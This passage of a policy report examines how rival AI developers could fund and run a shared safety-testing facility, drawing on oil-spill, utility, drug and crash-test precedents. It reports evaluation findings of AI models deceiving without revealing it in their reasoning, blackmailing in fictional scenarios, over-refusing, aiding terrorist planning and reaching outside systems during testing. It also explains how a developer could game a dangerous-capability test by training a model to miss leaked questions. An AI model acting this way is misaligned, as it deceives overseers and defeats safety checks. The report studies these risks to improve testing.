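**Equal shares** are simple to calculate and do not require any firm to reveal its revenue or plans. They favour the firms with the most to gain, which pay no more than anyone else. They fail when a small firm's share exceeds its benefit. If one of the three firms in the example gained only $80 million from the facility, it would refuse to pay $100 million, even if the total benefit were still $400 million. The smaller oil producers may have been in a similar position.

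**Shares by size** can keep small firms in the scheme. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects American nuclear plants for the industry, charges each utility by the number of reactors it owns. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, according to the commission, or an average of about $3.8 million for each of the 26 utilities whose chief executives attended INPO's meetings. Reactors are a good basis for fees because they are easy to count, hard to hide and dangerous in themselves.

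AI has no equally good unit. Charging by revenue would favour a start-up with a powerful model and few customers, and would lead to arguments about how much of Google's advertising income comes from AI. Computing power is probably closer to what makes a model dangerous, but outsiders can't easily check how much a developer has used, and the charge would favour developers that get more capability out of each chip. Either measure could also make the largest firm pay too much. If one firm had 60 percent of the three firms' revenue, its share of the $300 million facility would be $180 million, which is more than the facility is worth to it. A cap on each firm's share would fix that, but the other firms would have to pay more.

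**Fees per test** favour firms that release few models, but they let a developer save money by testing less. They also leave the facility short of income in a year with few tests. Suppose the facility costs $60 million a year to run and tests 30 models at $2 million each. If the number falls to 20, the fee must rise to $3 million, which may lead members to send even fewer.

Oil Spill Response Limited's *Activate Us* describes a better design. Each subscriber must register all its qualifying wells every year, and the organisation divides its total annual costs by the number of wells to set the fee per well. A subscriber pays for every well whether or not anything goes wrong. An AI facility could likewise charge for each frontier model a member releases and test it at no extra cost. The fee would still rise if there were fewer models, but nobody could lower its bill by skipping a test. The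 Helix cooperative goes further in rewarding use. The trade magazine JPT reported that, under an agreement that began in 2021, the cooperative pays Helix an annual retainer, and members get a credit against that retainer for each day they use one of two ships.

**Entry fees** stop firms from waiting until others have paid for construction. If a fourth firm joined later and paid only its share of the running costs, it would avoid the $75 million it would have paid toward construction had it joined at the start. If it instead paid a $75 million entry fee, with $25 million going to each founder, all four firms would have paid the same amount for construction. The founders could reasonably ask for somewhat more because they took the risk that the facility might fail.

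High entry fees favour the founders, who may welcome fewer competitors. The head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). That complaint was about who writes the rules, but an entry fee that start-ups could not afford would strengthen it. The fee should probably also fall over time, because new models can make a set of test questions obsolete within months, and latecomers should not have to pay for questions that no longer work.

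**In-kind contributions** favour firms that have useful equipment or experts to spare. ExxonMobil announced that BP had decided to join MWCC and had agreed to supply BP's underwater containment equipment. MWCC could deploy this equipment while it built its own system. Members of the Helix cooperative agreed to lend one another technical experts and critical equipment in an emergency.

Contributions of model credits are hard to value. A developer that gives $100 million of credits for its own models counts them at the price it charges customers. If it normally spends $40 million to serve that much usage, the credits cost it closer to $40 million, or less if the machines would otherwise have been idle. The facility can't use the credits to pay biologists or test a rival's model, and the donor may be able to withdraw them. Cash from another source can't replace access to an unreleased model.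 It therefore seems sensible to require every member to provide both model access and a minimum cash contribution.

**Government matching** increases the amount of testing that each dollar from a firm funds. In the three-firm fund of the previous section, voluntary payments stopped at $100 million and the joint optimum was $900 million. If the government added two dollars to every private dollar, the total would reach $900 million, with firms paying $300 million and taxpayers $600 million. If it added only one dollar, the total would be $400 million, and the firms would pay half. Matching favours the companies, although taxpayers also benefit from fewer accidents. The US government and vehicle makers have long shared the funding of the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution.

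Matched funding offers little protection if both sides cut their spending at once, as happened in American electricity research in the 1990s. Federal funding fell by about 30 percent between fiscal years 1995 and 1998, mainly because Congress was trying to reduce the budget, while the electricity companies were also cutting their spending. State research programmes shrank too, partly because they depended on contributions from those companies.

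### When electricity companies began to compete

American utilities founded the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in 1972 and funded it through voluntary membership contributions. Most of them were then monopolies in their own areas, so other utilities could use the results without taking their customers. State regulators let utilities recover their research spending from customers, so contributing cost their shareholders little.

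A 1992 federal law promoted competition in the wholesale power market, and many states began to consider letting customers choose their supplier. *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998), testimony by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reports that contributions to EPRI then fell from $424 million in 1994 to $300 million in 1996, in 1995 dollars. Of the 80 companies the office contacted, 12 left EPRI during this period, and most of the others stayed but paid less.

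GAO's *Federal Research* (1996) found that many utilities were moving from long-term joint projects to short-term private ones to gain a competitive edge. Research managers told GAO that they now judged projects by whether they would soon help lower electricity rates. Joint projects fared badly by that standard because they could help every competitor equally.

The cuts came before competition had fully arrived. Customers were still only beginning to choose their suppliers in March 1998, so the expectation of competition seems to have been enough to prompt the cuts. That expectation might not explain the whole decline, because the evidence is largely what managers told the auditors, and the office thought the economic consequences were unclear. EPRI was also mainly a research organisation, and its members probably feared a rival's accident less than AI developers do, which would have made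 contributions to EPRI easier to cut.

The decline is nevertheless a bad sign for voluntary funding in AI, where developers already compete and no regulator guarantees that customers will cover the cost of joint research. It also suggests that the number of members is a poor measure of an arrangement's health, since EPRI kept most of its members while losing nearly 30 percent of its income. A contract for a joint AI facility should therefore fix each developer's payments for several years, as well as requiring it to remain a member.

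Some utility managers and officials proposed a **compulsory levy**, a small charge on all electricity entering the transmission grid that no supplier could avoid. Utilities that paid for research would then not be at a disadvantage against those that paid nothing. Many research managers were reluctant to support any new charge, but they thought this one would be fairer than the existing system, in which some utilities and independent producers contributed nothing.

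Competition can erode even a compulsory levy. The Gas Research Institute, EPRI's counterpart in the natural gas industry, relied on a charge on gas that flowed through interstate pipelines. The rules tied the charge to pipeline rates, so a company that discounted its rates to match a competitor's could reduce its payments to the institute.

A government could put a similar levy on the computing power that developers buy or on the frontier models they release. The number of models would be easier to check, but developers could combine several models into one release to save money. Foreign developers might escape either charge unless it applied to everyone who sold in the country. A levy would give the facility an income that did not depend on pleasing its members, but the facility would then have less reason to give them tests they find useful.

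Demis Hassabis has proposed a testing body modelled on FINRA, which is funded by a levy. He has written that the body's funding would need to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry". It would have to attract excellent technical staff and pay for computing power for large-scale tests. A compulsory charge could avoid EPRI's problem, but voluntary contributions would depend on the leading developers' willingness to keep paying.

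### What AI developers have contributed so far

The main example of pooled money for AI safety testing is the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023 and has raised more than $10 million. According to the Forum, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI paid part of this, and three philanthropic organisations and the investor Jaan Tallinn paid the rest.

The fund made its first grants in April 2024, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. It has supported tests that any developer could use, including the Virology Capabilities Test by the biosecurity group SecureBio, which examines whether frontier models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* also mentions tests on bacterial threats. In December 2025 the fund announced more than $5 million for 11 further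 recipients. Their projects, described in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, include ways to detect AI agents that scheme against their users and a system for detecting disguised biological threats.

The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, so it seems to be using up a one-time fund rather than drawing on a regular budget. The grants do not give the developers a joint laboratory or a permanent testing staff.

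An outside organisation, Meridian, ran the fund until June 2025, when it announced its closure. The Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The change resulted from Meridian's closure, not from any known dispute over grants, but it put the money under the Forum, an association whose founding members are also the fund's main corporate donors. It also shows that a joint fund can depend on a small contractor staying open.

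Britain's AI Security Institute runs a larger fund, the Alignment Project, for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. By February 2026 it had more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI and an unspecified amount from Microsoft. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI said that its money would not influence which projects received grants, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The Alignment Project shows that rivals will pay into a government-controlled fund, but the money is for research rather than for testing their products.

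Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab has by far the largest funding. The government announced it in October 2026 and committed £100 million of public money. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing power, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology, will also take part, but the government did not put a value on their help.

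The government's description, in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, gives the lab two initial tasks: detecting new biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. The lab will therefore use AI models as tools to help test medical products, and is not a facility for testing the companies' models. The separate AI Security Institute, which received a further £120 million in the same package, tests frontier models before their release.

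The contributions to the lab are still useful evidence of how developers prefer to pay. Developers offered up to £200 million when they could give it mainly as their own products, whereas their joint cash fund for safety research has raised a little over $10 million, even with help from philanthropies. The comparison exaggerates the difference in generosity, because credits for those products cost less to provide than their face value. The companies may also have had commercial reasons to contribute, since the lab gives them good publicity and familiarises scientists with their models.

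None of these sums is large compared with what a developer spends. Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. Its maximum contribution to the British lab, about $134 million, is roughly 1.1 percent of that, even if it provides the whole amount in one year and at full price. A $100 million share of the facility in the example would be about 0.8 percent. The entire AI Safety Fund, which eight donors built up over several years, equals about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's 2025 expenses.

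The older precedents were much larger than the AI Safety Fund. Each founder of MWCC promised about 25 times as much as the whole fund has raised, and EPRI's members contributed about 30 times as much in 1996 alone, even after their cuts and without adjusting for inflation. The leading AI developers could afford a joint facility on that scale. But the oil companies needed theirs to drill, and no comparable rule yet requires American developers to take part in joint testing before they release a model.

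## How a shared facility tests rivals' products without exposing their secrets

A developer that joins a shared facility must trust it with an unreleased model, one of the most valuable things the company owns, even though competitors help pay the facility's staff. Suppose a developer is three weeks from a release and wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The facility needs enough access to find out, but the two rivals that co-fund it should learn nothing that helps them compete.

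### What the developer hands over

| Access | What testers can learn | What a rival could gain from it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access: testers send questions and read the answers | How the model behaves for a customer | Early knowledge of the model's abilities, and answers to train on |
| Reduced safeguards: the developer turns off some filters | What an attacker could get by defeating the filters | Knowledge of where the protections are weak |
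| Internal reasoning: testers read the text the model writes before it answers | Whether a harmless-looking answer conceals a plan | Worked examples of how the model solves problems |
| Weights: testers get the numbers that make up the trained model | Whether someone could retrain the model to remove its safeguards | The whole product |

Ordinary access, usually through an API (a connection that lets one company's software send questions to another's model), is not enough for the biological test. If a filter blocks a question, the testers learn that the filter works but not what the model knows, which matters because an attacker may find a way around the filter. So the developer relaxes some filters for the facility's account. OpenAI (2025), in its report on testing Anthropic's models, described this as common practice in tests for dangerous capabilities.

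The same report gives testers a reason to want access to a model's internal reasoning. When OpenAI's o3 model planned to lie, it typically stated this openly. Claude Opus 4 often avoided any language about deception, even when it went on to deceive. Testers could catch o3 fairly easily by reading its reasoning, but to catch Opus 4 they would have to compare its reasoning with its actions.

Few tests need the weights, and handing them over is by far the greatest risk, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. A sensible rule is to give testers only the access each test needs. For the biological test, that probably means a version of the model with reduced safeguards, along with access to its internal reasoning. Access to the weights would matter more if the developer planned to publish them.

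Even a model's answers have commercial value, because a company can use them to train a cheaper model, a technique called distillation. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, Ehsan (2026) calls distillation the quiet obstacle to testing between rivals. Any customer can already collect answers from a model on sale, so the added danger comes from giving testers access to unreleased models, reasoning text that customers can't see, and answers that the filters would normally block.

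Some outside evaluators now get access to much more than the model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four evaluators access based on what each assessment needs, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). A month earlier, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic had offered six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk team. Anthropic withheld user data, legal material and the architecture of its models. The architecture would be useful to a competitor, and METR can presumably judge most risks without it.

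### Where the model runs

If the model stays on the developer's servers, the weights never leave the company, but the developer's computers receive every test question. If the model moves to the facility, the questions stay private, but the facility has to guard the weights. A compromise is to run the model on a locked system that neither side fully controls. The facility's staff can question the model but not copy the weights, and the developer can't read their questions. Someone both sides trust would have to build and inspect that system.

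Some information is too sensitive to leave the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could examine it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system could summarise it for the auditors. They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their networks.

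Anthropic and OpenAI fear that evaluators who work inside their offices could take what they learn to a rival, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Measures under discussion in October 2026 included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator placed at one developer from working at another at the same time.

The second measure would remove much of the benefit of sharing. If a test takes six biosecurity specialists, a facility could use the same six for three developers in turn, but it would need 18 if each developer insisted on its own team and all three tested at once, and experts are already harder to find than money. Separating staff by task would need fewer specialists. The people who write questions and score answers could work on every developer's model without seeing code, training data or weights, and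 only the few who need that access would have to stay with one developer.

### Why developers must not see the questions

The facility also has to keep its test questions secret from the developers. Leaked questions usually raise exam scores, but a developer may want a low score on a test for dangerous knowledge. If it has seen the questions, it could train its model to refuse them or answer them wrongly without removing the underlying knowledge.

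Suppose a model would answer 60 percent of the questions on a 200-question test correctly. The developer has seen 50 of them and trained the model to get all 50 wrong. The model now answers 90 of the 200 correctly, or 45 percent. If the limit is 50 percent, the model appears safe, although it would help an attacker with almost any other question as much as before.

The facility can keep the answers and the scoring on its own computers and hold some questions back for later models. If a model gets none of the old questions right but 60 percent of equally hard new ones, the old ones have probably leaked. A leak can be accidental, since a stray copy of the test can end up in training text. The facility also needs to keep biological questions from the public, because an attacker could learn what to ask from a good list of them.

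Many of the people best able to write test questions work for member companies. The facility could accept a member's questions and leave them out when it tests that member's own model, but the three models would then face slightly different tests, making their scores harder to compare. It could instead pay outside specialists to write all the questions, which would cost more.

### Who sees the answers and the results

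Some of the answers may contain usable instructions for making a pathogen, and a rival could use them in bulk to train its own model. Only the scorers need to read them, and no scorer should work for a member company. The facility can also remove the developer's name from the answers. Anthropic hid which model had produced each conversation when it used its Claude model to score conversations with OpenAI's models and its own (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*), but the models occasionally named themselves.

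The developer should get its full results quickly so it can fix the faults, but its rivals should get much less. The facility could give members only a pooled result, such as the average of all their scores, but this hides little when there are so few members. If three developers average 50, one that scored 30 can work out that the other two averaged 60. With two members, each could calculate the other's exact score. A list of which models passed an agreed limit would reveal less about how capable each one is.

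Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and giving the public a summary or a version with the secrets removed. Readers also need to know what the testers saw. In its review of a 2025 Anthropic risk report, METR listed the kinds of evidence behind the company's claims, including test results and information about safeguards, and noted that much of this evidence was already public.

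Removing secrets from a report can cause disputes, because information that a developer regards as a trade secret may also show that its model is dangerous. The Indian Express reported that such overlaps had led to arguments and redactions. Anthropic's arrangement with METR limits redactions to narrow categories set in advance, according to Punto Informatico. Settling the categories before the test seems wise, because neither side yet knows which findings will be embarrassing.

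Rivals do need to hear about some findings at once, such as a trick that gets past several companies' filters. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced a voluntary agreement under which its member companies share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Felstead notes that very few details of how it works are public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the members have shared or how quickly. Any such exchange also has to leave out commercial information that antitrust law restricts, such as prices and release plans.

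### What the facility destroys

After the test, the facility can delete any weights it holds and close its special accounts. Deciding when to delete the model's answers is harder. Deleting them immediately protects the developer but prevents anyone from checking the scores.

OpenAI's experience in 2025 suggests that automatic scores are worth checking. In one test, automatic scoring made Anthropic's Claude models look slightly easier to trick into giving forbidden answers than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the errors and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the scoring software. If the answers had already been deleted, Anthropic would have been left with an unfairly low score. The facility could keep a sealed copy of the answers for a few months, to give the developer time to dispute the result, and then delete it.

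A contract can't make testers forget what they have learned. Brundage and colleagues call for a waiting period when people move between AI companies and auditors, mainly to keep auditors independent. The wait would also give a tester's knowledge time to go out of date, which happens quickly in AI.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic did a limited version of this without a shared facility. In June and early July 2025, each ran its internal tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies used public APIs, with some of the filters outside the models relaxed.

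Anthropic looked mainly for harmful tendencies, including flattery, help with misuse, self-preservation and attempts to evade oversight. In much of this testing, a version of Claude played users in invented situations and talked to each model. The main scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI tested whether the models obeyed higher-priority instructions and resisted tricks meant to get forbidden answers, and whether they made up facts or schemed against their users.

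| Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Needless refusals in extreme situations | o3 in about 4% of conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 in less than 1% |
| Anthropic | Fictional situations that tempt a model to blackmail someone | o3 did so in 9% of runs, o4-mini in 1% |
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores |
| OpenAI | Factual questions, without web searches | Claude models refused as many as 70% |
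| OpenAI | 13 situations that tempt a model to deceive, each run 100 times | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall |

Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which gave simulated users detailed help with tasks such as planning terrorist attacks, often after a simple request. Anthropic had given the models instructions that encouraged this, and filters it did not test might have stopped many of the requests in practice.

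Such results are hard to reduce to a ranking, as the answers to OpenAI's factual questions show. The Claude models rarely stated falsehoods because they often declined to answer. OpenAI's models answered far more questions correctly but also made more errors. On one set of questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

Both companies warned against exact comparisons between models. OpenAI had designed most of its deception scenarios to catch its own smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic had built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults, then had to alter them for o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic also ran many of the tests with software made for Claude, which is probably why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6 percent of conversations. Anthropic left out o3-pro, which did not work with its software, and could not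 run tests that depended on reading a model's private reasoning. A shared facility could remove some of these problems by building software that works with every member's models.

OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought that common software and standards would make the next round easier. Bowman and colleagues, however, wrote that direct coordination took substantial logistical work, and they expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. They saw more promise in publishing test materials for anyone to use, which takes less work but also lets developers see the test questions.

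The most important limit is that all the models were already public, so the testing could not stop a dangerous release. This also meant the companies exposed few secrets, since they did not have to hand over weights or reveal an unreleased product. The exercise is good evidence that rivals can find faults in each other's models and publish them without a quarrel, but weak evidence that they would do the same with a model three weeks from launch.

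### The second agreement

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had nearly reached a further agreement. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, each would have had API access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep the data from its tests. The deal would therefore have had the same main limit as the 2025 exercise.

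There is no public sign that this testing had begun by early December 2026. Rai described ongoing negotiations. Two days later, Ehsan wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan was relying on another outlet's summary, but the original headline fits Ehsan's account better because it put the near-agreement in the past.

Ehsan suggests that company lawyers might have objected because a rival that tests a model learns where it fails, and because the rival's written warning could become evidence in court if the developer releases the model anyway. A warning from any competent tester would create the same legal risk, but a neutral tester has no competing product to improve. OpenAI and Anthropic have since offered outside evaluators much deeper access than they are known to have offered each other, which is a point in favour of a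 facility whose staff work for none of its members.

### How drug companies shared toxicity tests

Drug companies had a similar problem. Each had developed its own laboratory methods to find out early whether a drug would poison the liver, kidneys or other organs. But the companies seldom compared them, so regulators had little basis for trusting the methods. In 2006, several competing companies formed the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium to share their methods and check one another's.

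Its first major success was in detecting kidney damage. The standard blood tests often show damage only after the kidneys have lost much of their function. The companies studied biomarkers, proteins in urine whose levels change when a drug injures the kidney. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration and its European counterpart accepted seven of them for use in rat studies alongside the older blood tests, but did not approve them for routine use in human trials.

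The Critical Path Institute, a non-profit that sells no drugs, managed the consortium's work under an agreement that covered confidentiality and intellectual property. Much of the evidence came from rats given substances already known to harm kidneys, such as the cancer drug cisplatin and the antibiotic gentamicin. A company could therefore show that a biomarker worked without revealing anything about a drug it hoped to sell.

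The companies called such work "precompetitive" because they competed to discover and sell drugs, and a better way to detect kidney damage did not give any of them a drug. A private test was also of limited use, because its owner still had to persuade regulators that the results were meaningful. Each firm gained more from a test that regulators accepted from every company than from a private one.

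AI developers could copy much of this. They could check a new virology test on older models that are already public, agree that it works, and then have the facility run it confidentially on each new model. The drug companies lost nothing by publishing their biomarkers, because publication doesn't change how a rat's kidney reacts to a drug. But an AI model can be trained on published test questions, so developers would have to share the evidence that a test works while keeping the questions from the people who train the models.

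### One place with everyone's secrets

A shared facility also gives thieves a more attractive target. Suppose three developers each have a 2 percent chance a year of having their model's weights stolen, and all three leave copies at a facility with a 1 percent chance a year of a break-in. Each developer's risk rises to about 3 percent, because it still keeps its own copy. The chance that all three models are stolen in the same year rises from about 1 in 125,000 (if the thefts are independent) to about 1 in 100.

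The simplest remedy is for the facility to hold fewer models at a time, and for shorter periods. If each model spends only two weeks a year there, and never at the same time as another, a thief who breaks in on a random day would have about a 1 in 26 chance of finding a given model. That reduces the extra risk to each developer from 1 percent to about 0.04 percent. The improvement would be much smaller against an intruder who stayed hidden in the facility's network for months and copied each model as it arrived. Leaving the weights on the developers' own servers avoids the extra risk of theft but exposes the questions.

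The tests themselves are hazardous. A biological testing facility would hold questions about dangerous pathogens, models with reduced safeguards and a collection of the most harmful answers. Someone who stole all of these would know what to ask and have a model that would answer. The facility can keep them on separate systems, run by separate staff, so that one break-in or one dishonest employee does not expose everything. It must also keep the models from reaching outside systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that models from more than one developer did so during testing in 2026.

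## How shared tests are designed, checked and gamed

A secure, confidential test can still be a bad one. If three developers rely on the same virology questions, and those questions don't cover what an attacker would need to know, all three could release dangerous models believing they are safe.

A shared test must first be valid, meaning that it measures the real hazard. The 2025 laboratory trial suggested that written tests can overestimate how much AI helps a novice with lab work. Other tests could underestimate a danger.

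The result should also be the same whoever runs the test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, a model that scored 63.7 on a general-knowledge test in one report and 48.8 in another because the testers used different software. If those had been its scores on a test of dangerous knowledge with a limit of 55, the model would have passed at one laboratory and failed at the other. Crash-test laboratories spend heavily on repeatability. A dummy can cost $200,000 and needs recalibrating every 75 crashes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Crash test* (2017).

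Finally, a test has to keep distinguishing between products as they improve. AI tests may not do so for long. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI.

Three developers that pool their safety testing can try a new test on more models than one could alone, compare their scores, and split the cost equally. The main risk is that a flaw in a shared test misleads all of them at once.

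### One test or two

Suppose a test misses 20 percent of dangerous models. A facility adds a second test with the same miss rate and holds back any model that fails either one. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, a dangerous model passes both only 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

Two tests' errors are rarely independent. If each test misses a hazard with probability *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both miss it with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), which is 0.04 + 0.16*ρ* when *p* = 0.2.

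| Correlation between the tests' errors | Dangerous models that pass both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

Errors become correlated when the same specialists write both sets of questions, when both teams imagine the same kind of attacker, or when the same software scores the answers. At a correlation of 1, the second test adds cost but no information. A second test also raises more false alarms. If two independent tests each wrongly flag 10 percent of safe models, together they flag 19 percent.

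When a single dangerous release could harm everyone, one shared test can be safer than a different test for each developer. Suppose three developers each have a dangerous model, and any one test has a 20 percent chance of passing such a model. If they share one test, and its flaw affects all three models alike, there is a 20 percent chance that all of them pass and an 80 percent chance that none does. If each uses its own independent test, the chance that all three pass falls to 0.8 percent, but the chance that at least one passes rises to about 49 percent. The average number of dangerous releases is 0.6 either way. Putting every model through more than one test is safer than either arrangement.

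### The crash test that improved one side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has more experience than any AI tester with how companies respond when a shared test changes. Three insurance associations founded it in 1959, according to IIHS's *Who we are*, and it became an independent research organisation about a decade later. More than 100 competing insurers now fund it. Each contributes in proportion to its premiums, according to IIHS's *Membership*, and a new member pays 20 percent of its full share at first and the full amount in the fifth year. The carmakers whose products IIHS tests do not fund it, so it is a better precedent for designing tests than for getting manufacturers to pay for them.

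In 1995, IIHS began running a frontal test in which 40 percent of the car's width hits a barrier. By 2012 nearly every car did well on it, yet people were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS found that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of well-rated cars were "small overlap" crashes, in which only a front corner of the car hits something, such as a tree or pole. These crashes often miss the structure meant to absorb the impact.

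*Development of a frontal small overlap crashworthiness evaluation test* (Mueller, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) describes 16 full-scale crashes run to design a new test. The crashes used three midsize models, which hit barriers and other cars in up to six arrangements. In the test IIHS adopted, a car moving at 40 miles per hour hits a rigid barrier with the outer 25 percent of its width on the driver's side. IIHS rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor based on how far the structure pushes into the cabin, what the dummy's sensors record, and how well the belts and airbags control the dummy.

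In the first results, released in August 2012, only three of 11 luxury and near-luxury cars were rated good or acceptable, Insurance Journal (2012) reported, while models from Mercedes-Benz, Audi and Lexus were rated poor. The ratings may have affected sales. *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test* found that the dealers that gave sales figures sold 41 percent more Volvo S60s in the week after that model's good rating than in the week before. This is weak evidence because it compares single weeks and includes only dealers that chose to report their sales, but it suggests why a carmaker would care about the ratings.

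Carmakers responded quickly. By mid-2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). The carmakers strengthened the cabin, extended bumpers and lengthened the side airbags.

IIHS then took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side, which its test did not cover. Only the Hyundai Tucson performed well enough for a good rating. Three others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin than in the driver's-side test, and a door came open. On the Nissan Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. When engineers removed the bumper covers, they could see that the two sides of the RAV4 and the Rogue differed. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5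 looked symmetrical but also protected the passenger's side less well, probably because their makers used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side.

Calling all of this cheating would be too harsh, because cars always carry a driver but often no passenger, and IIHS had encouraged companies to fix the driver's side first if that meant improving more vehicles sooner. *IIHS finds front passenger gets less crash protection, may add new test* reported that Toyota gave the same explanation. But buyers who saw a good rating could not tell that it applied to only one seat.

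IIHS also repeated its older 40 percent test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, and both did well. Becky Mueller, an IIHS engineer, pointed out that carmakers design many models for sale worldwide, and that countries where people drive on the left run the same test on the other side of the car. By contrast, only IIHS ran the small-overlap test. Two cars are a small sample, but this is direct evidence that a second tester who works differently can keep carmakers from neglecting what the first doesn't check.

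In 2017 IIHS added a passenger's-side test and required a good or acceptable result for its top award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating. But Ford had reinforced only the driver's side of its 2017 Escape, probably before the SUV results came out, and The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) reported a poor rating for the passenger's side.

IIHS did not have time to crash every model itself, so it let carmakers run the test by its method and submit video and data (IIHS, *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings*, 2017). IIHS staff evaluated the submissions, with occasional audit tests. The redesigned Mazda CX-5 got its passenger-side rating from a test that Mazda ran. An AI testing facility with too few staff could also let developers run its tests, but they would have to see the questions.

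IIHS's tests also overlooked the back seat, which took longer to fix. In vehicles from model year 2007 onward, a belted person in the back seat is 46 percent more likely to suffer a fatal injury than one in the front, according to IIHS's *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs*. The gap arose because companies improved belts and airbags only in the front, not because the back seat became more dangerous. IIHS updated its 40 percent test in 2022 to cover the back seat, and a year later it changed the scoring because the first version gave undeserved credit for a high shoulder belt. Five vehicles' ratings rose and eight fell. IIHS had told carmakers in advance that the scoring would change, and starting with a simpler method gave them a reason to improve a year sooner.

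### Whether better ratings save lives

Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, compared ratings with deaths in frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020. After they adjusted for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics, a driver in a good-rated vehicle was 12 percent less likely to die than one in a poor-rated vehicle. The reduction was 11 percent for acceptable ratings and 5 percent for marginal ones, though the 5 percent reduction was not statistically significant. The test therefore seems to separate poor vehicles from acceptable and good ones, but the top two grades differ little in death risk.

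The study has other limits. Both researchers work for IIHS, and good-rated cars may have been better in ways they did not adjust for. Federal records also do not identify small-overlap crashes, so the comparison covers all frontal crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) argues that the effect is probably much larger in small-overlap crashes. If those crashes caused a quarter of frontal deaths and the redesigns helped in no others, good-rated cars would have to prevent nearly half of the deaths in them to produce a 12 percent overall reduction.

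The share is open to dispute. *An Examination of Crash and NASS Data to Evaluate the Field Relevance* (Prasad, Dalmotas and German, 2014) estimated that the test represents 3 to 8 percent of all fatal crashes. Because that figure covers every kind of fatal crash, it does not directly contradict the institute's quarter, but it suggests a narrower hazard. If the estimate is right, much of the measured benefit must come from stronger cabins in other crashes, or from differences between the cars that are unrelated to the test. The evidence for the institute's earlier test is similar. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) reported a clear trend toward fewer deaths in better-rated vehicles, but the trend did not appear in every group of vehicles and was not always statistically significant.

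AI testers cannot yet check their tests this way. Car safety researchers can study thousands of fatal crashes, but there is no comparable record of biological attacks to show whether models with worse scores cause more harm. Because AI testers have to rely on substitutes such as the laboratory trial, errors in a shared test are harder to discover.

### How AILuminate grades chatbots

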